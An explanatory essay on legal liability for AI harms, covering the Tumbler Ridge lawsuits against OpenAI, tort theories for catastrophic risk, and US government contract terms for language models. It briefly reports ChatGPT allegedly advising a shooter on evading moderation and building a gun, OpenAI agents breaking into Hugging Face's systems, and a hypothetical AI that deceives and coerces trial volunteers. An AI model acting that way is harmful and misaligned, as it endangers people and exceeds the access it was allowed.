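On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. Its employees discussed calling the police but decided against it, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

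Victims of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting, their families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in federal court in California. The victims and families accuse it of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. British Columbia has no regulatory power in that court and must prove its case like any other plaintiff. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss by mid-September.

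OpenAI argues that it doesn't have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026)). People normally have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime unless they have a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. The therapist's duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which held that therapists have such a relationship with their patients. In 2018, the California Supreme Court held that universities also have one with their students, so it is willing to recognize new relationships. But OpenAI had no connection to the people in Tumbler Ridge, and a company with hundreds of millions of users knows most of them much less well than a therapist knows a patient.

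The plaintiffs have a way around this problem because the special-relationship rule protects only people who fail to help, not those who make the danger worse. According to *Mother Jones*, ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on avoiding OpenAI's moderation and on making a gun with a 3D printer. If so, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI owed ordinary care because its product had increased the risk. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It also says her use fell by more than 90 percent after she complained about the newer models and said she would switch to other tools.

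A broad duty to warn would have drawbacks. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If OpenAI wrongly reported one in 100,000 of them each week, police would receive more than 7,000 false reports a week, some of which could send armed officers to the home of someone who was writing fiction. The duty could also discourage monitoring, since a company that never looked for threats would have none to report. A narrower rule could avoid much of this by requiring a report only when trained staff had read the messages and concluded that someone planned serious violence. The plaintiffs would still have to show that a report in June 2025 would probably have prevented a shooting eight months later.

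Federal privacy law does not clearly prevent chatbot makers from reporting emergencies to the authorities. The Stored Communications Act limits what some online services may disclose, but it lets them report an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, though it does not require them to.

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley has not yet ruled on the duty to warn. On December 3, she refused to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations secret (Faisal, 2026, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*). Tactical advice and instructions for making weapons will stay sealed. The ruling does not address liability, but it lets the public compare OpenAI's description of its safeguards with what ChatGPT wrote.

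OpenAI makes a similar argument in a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

### How a jury treated Tesla's Autopilot

Jurors have already divided blame between a careless person and an automated system. In 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and reached down for it. His car went through a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed, and he admitted that he wasn't watching the road.

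The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that its advertising encouraged them to trust the system too much. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame for the crash. On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami found that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings. It assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla. The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, leaving Tesla to appeal.

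The case helps chatbot plaintiffs because Tesla was still partly responsible after a user broke the rules, even toward people who had never bought its product. The punitive award also shows how angry a jury can become when it thinks a company oversold its safeguards. But Tesla lacked the two defenses that chatbot makers rely on most, that their software is not a product and that its output is speech. Nobody disputes that a car is a product, and Autopilot steers and brakes without expressing any ideas.

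### Defenses that could end a case early

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has protected websites from most suits over their users' posts since 1996. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. OpenAI invoked it in the Raines' case and can argue that its models rework text other people wrote and respond to a user's own prompts. But the statute does not protect a company that is responsible even "in part" for creating the information, and ChatGPT composes its own answers. The law's two main sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it doesn't cover generative AI. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's suit.

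The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers needed liver transplants after trusting a guidebook, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. A chatbot's bad advice looks similar to a book's. But the same opinion suggested that software might be a product if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do. Plaintiffs therefore try to base their claims on how the model was designed and tested, not on particular sentences it wrote. In the Florida State case, one victim's widow has told the court that the First Amendment can't shield OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

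Free speech has limits when a publisher intentionally helps a criminal. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals. The Tumbler Ridge families would struggle to show that OpenAI had similar intent, and its 1,800 refusals would be evidence that it did not. Their negligence claim, which does not depend on intent, looks stronger than their aiding and abetting claim.

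OpenAI also blames users' misconduct. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, it said Adam broke its terms of use, which required minors to have parental permission and prohibited attempts to get around its safeguards. In California, a user's fault normally reduces the damages, as it did for Tesla in Florida. Misuse excuses the company completely only if it was unforeseeable and was the real cause of the injury. OpenAI could easily have foreseen that a teenager would ignore its terms. A mass shooter's crimes are further from any use the company encouraged, so a judge might treat them as the sole legal cause of the deaths.

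OpenAI's terms contain an arbitration clause, which can move a dispute from a public court to a private decision-maker, with no jury and very little chance of appeal. The clause is hard to apply to the injury suits because minors can usually cancel their contracts, parents suing for wrongful death often have claims of their own, and strangers such as Doe never agreed to the terms. Adult users who survived are the plaintiffs most likely to be forced into arbitration. Microsoft, also a defendant in some of the injury suits, recently failed to force ChatGPT users into arbitration in an antitrust case (Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

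### Bills to widen or narrow liability

Congress could settle several of these disputes by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products, so OpenAI could no longer defend itself by calling ChatGPT a service. It would also let injured people sue developers in federal court and stop companies from using their terms of service to waive users' rights.

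Other bills would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would give them immunity for errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models, if the developers publish technical details about how the models work. A 2026 Illinois bill, which OpenAI supported, would shield frontier developers from suits over the largest harms if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Supporters can say that such bills reward transparency, but a company could earn immunity by describing its precautions, even poor ones, and injured people would lose the chance to have a jury judge those precautions.

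Since January 2026, California's law on companion chatbots has required operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Because the legislature has already set part of the standard of care, a plaintiff suing under the law doesn't have to persuade a judge to create one.

### Did the suits make chatbots safer?

Companies have announced many safety features since the first suits, often within days of a filing, but they usually faced other pressures at about the same time.

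| Date | Change | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announced protections for minors and a pop-up pointing to a crisis line | Garcia sued |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls | Two Texas families sued |
| August 26, 2025 | OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards | The Raines sued the same day |
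| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI launched parental controls | The Raines' suit, an FTC inquiry and a Senate hearing |
| November 25, 2025 | Character.AI finished removing open-ended chat for under-18s | More suits, the FTC inquiry, California's chatbot law and a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors |
| January 2026 | OpenAI began using software to estimate which ChatGPT users were minors | Seven more suits, and California's law took effect |
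| February 2026 | OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Many suits blamed GPT-4o, but few users still chose it |
| August 2026 | OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers | Dozens of suits, Florida's case and a 42-state investigation |

The parental controls are the change most likely to have resulted from litigation. OpenAI introduced them about a month after the Raines asked a court to order them, and they can alert parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress, which the Raines had also requested. But the controls work only if a parent and child link their accounts, and OpenAI did not meet the family's demand that conversations about suicide methods end automatically.

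The list of safeguards OpenAI published on the day of the filing is weaker evidence of the lawsuit's effect than it looks. OpenAI could not have planned them all in a day, so it had either started earlier or known the suit was coming. It had already introduced break reminders in early August.

Meta's experience suggests that companies might have made similar changes without being sued over a death. In August 2025, Reuters published internal Meta rules that let its chatbots flirt with children, and a senator opened an investigation. Meta responded that month by saying it would train the chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers. Within 16 days of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI likewise promised the Canadian government that it would strengthen its procedure for referring threats to the police.

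Internal documents could show why a company made a change, and plaintiffs can demand them once a case gets past the motions to dismiss, but settlements often keep that evidence private. To avoid discouraging companies from fixing dangers, California bars plaintiffs from using safety changes made after an injury to prove negligence. The state's supreme court held in 1974 that this rule does not apply to strict liability. If Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a product, the Raines could show the jury OpenAI's parental controls as evidence that a safer design had been possible all along.

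Doe's case most clearly links legal pressure to a company's conduct. Edelson PC says her former boyfriend's account was active and unrestricted until her lawyers demanded action, and OpenAI suspended it after they gave notice of the emergency application. Her own report five months earlier had not led to a suspension. But the suspension affected only one user, and OpenAI remained free to reverse it.

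## Whether liability can deter a catastrophe

The chatbot suits concern a few victims each, and the families can usually read what the model wrote. An engineered epidemic or an attack on a power grid might harm millions of people, most of whom had never used the model involved. In the RAND report *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) concluded that careless developers already face significant liability under tort law. But they thought states might differ widely on how much a developer owes when someone else misuses its model.

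### Disasters that a criminal causes

A negligent company is liable only for the kinds of harm it could reasonably have foreseen, though it need not have foreseen the exact chain of events. Developers' own reports provide some evidence of what they could foresee. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In June 2026, it reported that one model had reached that point, according to Ramakrishnan in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. After that report, OpenAI could hardly argue that a biological attack by a novice was unforeseeable.

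The attacker's crime is a bigger obstacle, because courts sometimes treat it as a superseding cause, which breaks the legal link between someone else's earlier carelessness and the harm. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued a company they said had made the bomb's ammonium nitrate, and lost in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998) partly for this reason. But in 2003, a federal judge let victims of the September 11 attacks sue the airlines and Boeing. He reasoned that the crash of a hijacked plane was a foreseeable danger of poor passenger screening and weak cockpit doors.

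A frontier model's safeguards are more like the cockpit door than the fertilizer, because developers install them to stop misuse. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also watch for attackers and cut them off. A developer that publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run or alter it, loses that control and is in a position closer to the fertilizer maker's. Its decision to publish could still be negligent.

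A developer should not have to pay for every crime its model makes easier. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to rob a cryptocurrency wallet, and doubts that any court would hold the developer liable for that alone. Courts already let car dealers sell cars without checking buyers' driver's licenses. But he calls it indefensible to say that developers should never pay for misuse.

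### Proving that the model made the difference

The victims of a cyberattack would have to show that the attacker would have failed, or done less damage, without the model. A skilled attacker might have managed alone or used a competitor's model. If the developer ran the model on its own servers, a court may be able to settle the question from the logs, but an attacker who downloaded the weights may leave no such record. Ramakrishnan observes that this gives developers a perverse incentive to release the weights, which is riskier.

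Victims must also show that the developer's carelessness, not just its model, caused the harm. If the developer skipped a safety test, they would need to show that the test would have found the problem and led the developer to change the release. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that this will often be impossible because nobody can trace the cause through the model's inner workings.

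Ramakrishnan expects courts to relax the requirement, as they have in other difficult cases. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died of a rare lung disease after a Navy hospital prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. The appeals court allowed the inference that the overdose had killed her, reasoning that an overdose is wrongful because it makes such harm more likely. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the court allowed women who could not identify the maker of a drug that had injured them to recover from several manufacturers in proportion to their market share.

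Market-share liability would suit AI poorly, because the manufacturers it was applied to had sold the same drug, while models differ in what they can do and which requests they refuse. The reasoning in *Zuchowicz* is more promising, but a judge willing to infer causation in one patient's case may be stricter when the same inference would bankrupt a company.

### Losses without injury or damage

A cyberattack could shut down thousands of businesses without damaging their property. Negligence law generally does not compensate such purely economic losses. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of households out of a Los Angeles neighborhood. The court saw no workable way to limit who could sue. A developer could therefore cause billions of dollars in lost income and owe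 little of it, even if it could afford to pay.

Ramakrishnan calls such gaps "remedial black holes". He proposes that developers have a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let outsiders sue an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee who had defrauded them. The new duty would clearly help a person whom an AI agent had defrauded, but it would do less for shops that lose sales when an agent shuts down somebody else's payment network.

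### The missing standard of care

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company must take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss, so even very improbable disasters can justify expensive precautions. A one-in-a-million chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe is an expected loss of $100 million, and a developer should spend up to that amount to eliminate the risk. But no one can measure such a probability, and experts' estimates differ widely.

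Jurors are therefore likely to compare a developer with its competitors. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey warned that falling behind the industry's leading practices, such as trying rigorously to make a model misbehave before releasing it, increases a company's exposure to liability. But matching the industry is not always enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held a company liable for sending out tugboats without working radios, even though most tugs had none.

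A plaintiff who wants a court to hold a developer to a higher standard than industry practice will need an expert witness, and may struggle to find one. As Ramakrishnan notes, many independent testers used to work for the frontier developers and may still own their shares, and the testers' organizations depend on the developers for access to models. He would let a jury infer negligence from a model's behavior alone if the behavior was clearly a malfunction, such as conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Courts already allow a similar inference under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), for example when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passerby.

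The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose work courts often follow, is trying to supply clearer rules. Its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* began in October 2024 and aims to derive principles from existing tort doctrines. Mark Geistfeld of New York University leads the drafting, according to Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes into Focus*, and Ramakrishnan is also taking part. The project's advisers met to discuss a draft in June 2026, and the institute's *The ALI Reporter* (2026) still listed the project as current that summer. Judges may adopt the finished principles but will not have to. Since the project builds on existing doctrine, it seems more likely to refine negligence law than to replace it.

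### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

Even a perfect standard of care would leave the judgment-proof problem, which is that a company can't pay for harm that exceeds its assets. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $10 trillion in harm and the company responsible could pay $1 trillion. Under strict liability, the company would bear only a tenth of the expected cost, so it would reject any precaution that cost more than a tenth of the expected harm it prevented. The company might pay even less, because its shares would probably collapse after the disaster, and it would pay nothing in the case of human extinction, since nobody would be left to sue.

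Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence rule partly because a company can escape liability by taking enough care. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2 percent chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe if it takes no precautions. The developer can choose one of three safety programs. The last two columns of the table below follow from his figures.

| Program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Expected damages the developer could pay |
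|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive program is best for society. Under strict liability, a purely self-interested developer would choose the basic one, which costs it $60 million including expected damages. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced program, which costs it $50 million, if that would satisfy a court. But if the court required the comprehensive program, the developer would do better to stay with the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan says negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt either of the costlier programs, but in his own example the incentive is strong enough only for the advanced one.

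Liability can even make a company more reckless after an accident. A company that expects a ruinous judgment may gamble on a risky new model that could earn enough to save it, since it has little left to lose.

### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk while they still can, through punitive damages after a smaller accident that could have been much worse. He gave an example in an interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024). An AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The injuries are limited, but they show that the developer released a system that will deceive and coerce people. A more capable system with the same flaw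 might have done far greater harm.

In simplified form, the award is:

*punitive award = chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe ÷ chance of the smaller accident*

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a smaller accident. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million. Dividing that by one in a thousand gives an award of $100 billion for the smaller accident. Before release, the developer then faces an expected cost of $100 million from that award, so it has the same financial reason to be careful as if it could pay for the catastrophe itself.

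The scheme depends on catastrophes having smaller, more likely precursors. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that the scheme would probably not deter a disaster that was unlikely to produce near misses. A developer might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. In theory, the formula corrects for this. If the developer halved the chance of the smaller accident but not of the catastrophe, the award would double to $200 billion, and its expected cost would stay at $100 million. But a court could make that correction only if it knew the probabilities of both the accident and the catastrophe.

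An economic model by Chen and colleagues supports part of Weil's approach. They find that making developers pay damages that exceed the harm from ordinary accidents can reduce excessive autonomy in AI products and benefit society, even when it discourages some research. But in their model, liability can't produce the ideal result when research could specifically reduce the extreme risk, and regulation that limits that risk can do better.

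### The constitutional limit on punitive damages

Courts could not easily adopt Weil's formula on their own. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a jury awarded $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. The Supreme Court overturned the award and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process. If the victims of the smaller accident proved $10 million in losses, a nine-to-one ratio would allow $90 million in punitive damages, less than a thousandth of the $100 billion in the example. Their losses would have to exceed $11 billion to justify the full award at that ratio.

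The limit on punitive damages is not absolute. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld punitive damages of 526 times the compensatory damages, and several justices considered the harm the defendant's plan might have caused if it had succeeded. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that juries can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who aren't parties to the case. The punitive award Weil proposes would depend almost entirely on the danger to such people.

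A legislature could write the formula into a statute, which would give developers fair warning and let juries award punitive damages without finding malice or recklessness. The constitutional limit on such damages would still apply, so developers would almost certainly challenge the first large award.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Weil also wants developers to pay for some accidents without proof of carelessness, a rule known as strict liability. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law classes such activities as abnormally dangerous because they are uncommon and create large risks even when people take care. Strict liability would make developers count the remaining risk when they decide whether to build a model at all, which Shavell argues negligence law fails to do.

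Ramakrishnan replies that negligence can also cover the decision to release a model. He cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground. Lord Reid, one of the judges, said that if cricket could not be played there without substantial risk, it should not be played there at all. This precedent is weaker than his remark suggests, because the cricket club won. The judges thought the chance of injuring a passerby was small enough to ignore. They might have taken the same chance much more seriously if the possible harm had been an epidemic.

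Courts have reasons to resist Weil's comparison. They generally apply strict liability to people who use a dangerous thing, not those who sell it, so the rule would fit a developer's own experiments better than a customer's crimes. The latest version of the Restatement, the American Law Institute's influential summary of tort law, also excludes activities in common use from strict liability. As more companies build powerful models, developers will find it easier to argue that this exclusion covers their work.

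Opponents also fear that the rule would hold back useful products. A developer would pay for all the harm its model caused but earn only part of the benefit it created. It might therefore stop a medical chatbot from suggesting a diagnosis, even if the advice saved many more people than it harmed. Ramakrishnan points to vaccines, which some manufacturers probably stopped making because of liability. Shavell and Weil would subsidize the benefits instead of reducing the liability. But a general subsidy would not change the chatbot's answers, because the developer would receive the money no matter how cautious its model was.

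The argument about lost benefits is much weaker for the most dangerous capabilities. Very few customers need a model that can design a new pathogen. A legislature could probably define that capability and apply strict liability to it without much effect on ordinary uses. Hacking would be harder to define, because the skill that lets a model break into a power company's systems also helps the company's engineers find the weaknesses in them first.

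Developers of open models can't monitor or recall them, so under strict liability they could owe damages for misuse many years later. Some would stop publishing weights, which outside researchers need to study how models work. Ramakrishnan also warns that strict liability could have the opposite effect and encourage a developer to publish weights to avoid being traced, since victims may be unable to prove which open model an attacker used. Under negligence, a jury could at least hold the decision to publish against the developer.

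Critics who distrust juries have a better case against Weil's punitive damages than against strict liability. Strict liability would relieve jurors of judging whether a technical precaution was reasonable, but the punitive formula would require them to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If they estimated one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the $100 billion award would become $1 trillion.

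### Liability as the main safeguard

Weil and Ramakrishnan have also disagreed about how much to rely on tort law. In Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers create risks for other people without bearing the cost.

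Ramakrishnan has since moved further from Weil. In a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, he wrote that detailed regulation might be premature. By 2026, he thought rules that apply before harm occurs were urgently needed, partly because liability can discourage developers from investigating their own models. A company that tests for a danger creates evidence that it knew about the danger, which could help a plaintiff win punitive damages. This matters more in AI than in most industries because so much of the expertise needed to discover new risks is inside the companies.

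Legislatures could reduce this problem without creating a regulator. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that failed to look for a harm, disclose it, or hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable for not hiring investigators. That threat might influence executives even if the company could never pay for the harm, though their own wealth would also be tiny compared with it. Ramakrishnan still doubts that these changes would be enough.

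### The Hugging Face attack as a damages claim

Hugging Face would avoid some of these obstacles if it sued OpenAI for damages, because no outside criminal was involved and OpenAI admits what its agents did. Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer negligence from behavior like the break-in. A product defect claim would fit poorly, because OpenAI had not sold the agents to anyone.

The type of loss would be a bigger obstacle. If Hugging Face mainly spent money on investigating the attack and securing its servers, a court might treat that as purely economic loss. Ramakrishnan describes a very similar hypothetical in which a model repeatedly enters a database and damages nothing, but forces the database's owner to spend heavily on protection. He concludes that existing tort law offers no remedy, citing *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). In that case, the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's trespass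 claim against a former employee whose mass emails had not harmed its computers.

California's computer crime statute would give Hugging Face another way to sue. It lets the owner of a computer system recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered it, but only if the intruder acted knowingly. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also allows some private suits, but expressly rules out claims over negligently designed software.

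The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under the California statute on September 29, 2026, alleging that the company had knowingly caused the unauthorized access, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy helps LASST, but it does not prove that OpenAI knew what its agents were doing.

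LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission. It is not seeking damages, and Hugging Face is not a party to the case (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit." California's suit does not seek compensation for Hugging Face either. By early December, no victim of the attack appeared to have sued for damages.

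Hugging Face tried to negotiate instead. It asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and full records of what the agents had done, but by July 27 OpenAI had agreed to neither, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. Four days later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the two companies were having "good conversations". Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, thought he was hinting that his company was too small to fight a frontier developer in court. A private deal might compensate Hugging Face well, but Weil's punitive damages require someone to sue after a near miss, and a victim that depends on good relations with the largest AI companies may prefer to settle.

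## What governments require when they buy AI

A government that buys AI can set its terms before anyone comes to harm, whereas Hugging Face could bargain with OpenAI only after the attack. It can demand tests, reports and other precautions without persuading a judge that negligence or nuisance law requires them. The federal government's most detailed contract terms so far for large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, took effect in October 2026. They deal mainly with data, political bias and foreign suppliers, and only slightly with the dangers of frontier models.

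### How a purchasing term becomes a duty

A federal purchasing requirement often begins as a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The memo binds agencies, not companies, so an agency carries it out by writing a clause into its contracts. A company that signs such a contract takes on the duty. The agency may also ask the company to certify that it complies.

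Officials can then check compliance by requesting documents, auditing records or testing the product. If the company has broken the clause, the agency can terminate the contract for cause. For serious misconduct, it can also debar the company from new federal contracts, usually for no more than three years. Officials may use debarment only to protect the government, not to punish the company, so a missed deadline would rarely lead to debarment.

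The False Claims Act makes lying about compliance much more expensive. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30 percent of the money recovered. This matters for AI because a developer's staff may know about a failed safeguard that no outsider could detect.

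In July 2025, the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with security flaws while claiming its software met security standards. A former manager brought the case and received $1.9 million. The Justice Department did not have to allege that anyone had exploited the flaws. An AI developer that falsely certified that it had tested a model could face a similar claim, even if the model never hurt anyone.

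In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court limited such claims to breaches of material terms, meaning terms that could influence the government's decision to pay. If officials keep paying a company they know is breaking a term, that is strong evidence that the term is not material. Specific terms are also easier to enforce than vague ones. A jury can decide whether a company trained a model on data it had promised not to use, but it would struggle to decide whether the company had made "reasonable efforts" to build an objective model.

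### From the 2025 memos to a contract clause

OMB issued two AI memos in April 2025, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. M-25-21 requires agencies to test an AI system and assess its likely effects before using it for a "high-impact" purpose, such as deciding who receives a benefit. M-25-22 tells agencies to stop vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent, to avoid depending on a single vendor, and to favor American AI. Neither memo covers national security systems.

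President Trump added a political requirement in July 2025. His executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* directs agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December, OMB's memo M-26-04 directed agencies to revise their purchasing policies and imposed documentation and disclosure duties on vendors, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Agencies can collect system cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and testing. Frontier developers' cards often report tests for hacking or biological dangers, but the memo does not require those tests, and the documents it covers are meant mainly as evidence about bias.

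The General Services Administration (GSA) turned these policies into a contract clause. GSA runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of prenegotiated contracts from which agencies order commercial products, so one change to its terms can affect many agencies and thousands of vendors. The law firm Bradley (2026) expected a government-wide rule to come later, because M-25-22 directs every agency to adopt similar requirements.

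GSA released the first draft of its AI clause on March 6, 2026, shortly after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". GSA used its routine process for updating Schedule contracts instead of formal rulemaking, which left vendors little time to comment. After vendors protested, GSA extended the deadline, published a much-revised draft on June 17 and took comments until August.

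The final text took effect on October 19 as a class deviation, which is an agency's decision to depart from its own regulations for a whole class of contracts. Contracting officers can also add the clause to existing contracts. It remains policy until GSA rescinds it or adopts it through formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). GSA could therefore introduce it quickly, but a later administration could drop it just as quickly.

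### Three versions of the clause

GSA's March draft of the clause covered every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". In June, the agency narrowed it to LLMs that process government data and exempted those built into common products such as word processors. The final version covers LLM products the government buys, including document tools in which the LLM is a material feature. It does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley.

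| Term | March draft | June revision | Final text | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government data | No training on it | No selling it either | Also protects records that reveal how agencies work | Data protection |
| Foreign AI | Banned | US-controlled models preferred, minor foreign parts allowed | Looser rules for fully open models | Supply security |
| Neutrality | Model must be "neutral, nonpartisan" | No deliberate partisan judgments, even in prompts | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity | Political neutrality |
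| Weaker safeguards | Notice within 7 days | Notice within 7 days | Notice within 7 days | Frontier safety, in part |
| Suppliers | Contractor responsible for any AI supplier | Separate duties for four kinds of supplier | Duties only for suppliers that handle government data | Data protection |
| Cost of removing a model after termination | No cap | Cap, percentage left blank | Capped at 25% of the order | Enforcement |

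### Data, incidents and changes to the model

Both drafts gave the government full ownership of what its staff enter into a model and what the model produces. Vendors could not use that data to improve a model or guide their marketing. The final text adds protection for "government usage context", meaning records created by an agency's use of the model that reveal something about its work. For example, a sudden rise in one office's use of a model might reveal a secret project, even if the log contained none of the questions staff asked. When the contract ends, the contractor must delete the government's data and any model weights fine-tuned for the government, unless the government directs otherwise.

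Privacy requirements can conflict with safety. The March draft required "eyes off" handling, which let a vendor's staff read government data only when strictly necessary to run the system or respond to an incident. The June revision called for automated controls that would stop staff from seeing the data at all, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. A developer that can't read conversations would find it harder to notice a hacker using a stolen government account, or to work out why an agent had misbehaved. The final text strikes a better balance by letting companies that provide security, maintenance and similar services see the data "only to the extent necessary".

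GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft, also required contractors to report a security incident within 72 hours to the contracting officer and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. They had to send daily updates until they resolved it and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days. The draft used a 2014 federal law's definition of an incident, which includes any event that unlawfully endangers "an information system". Read literally, this definition would cover an agent breaking into Hugging Face. But the clause governs AI supplied under a contract, so a developer could reasonably argue that an escape during unrelated research didn't count.

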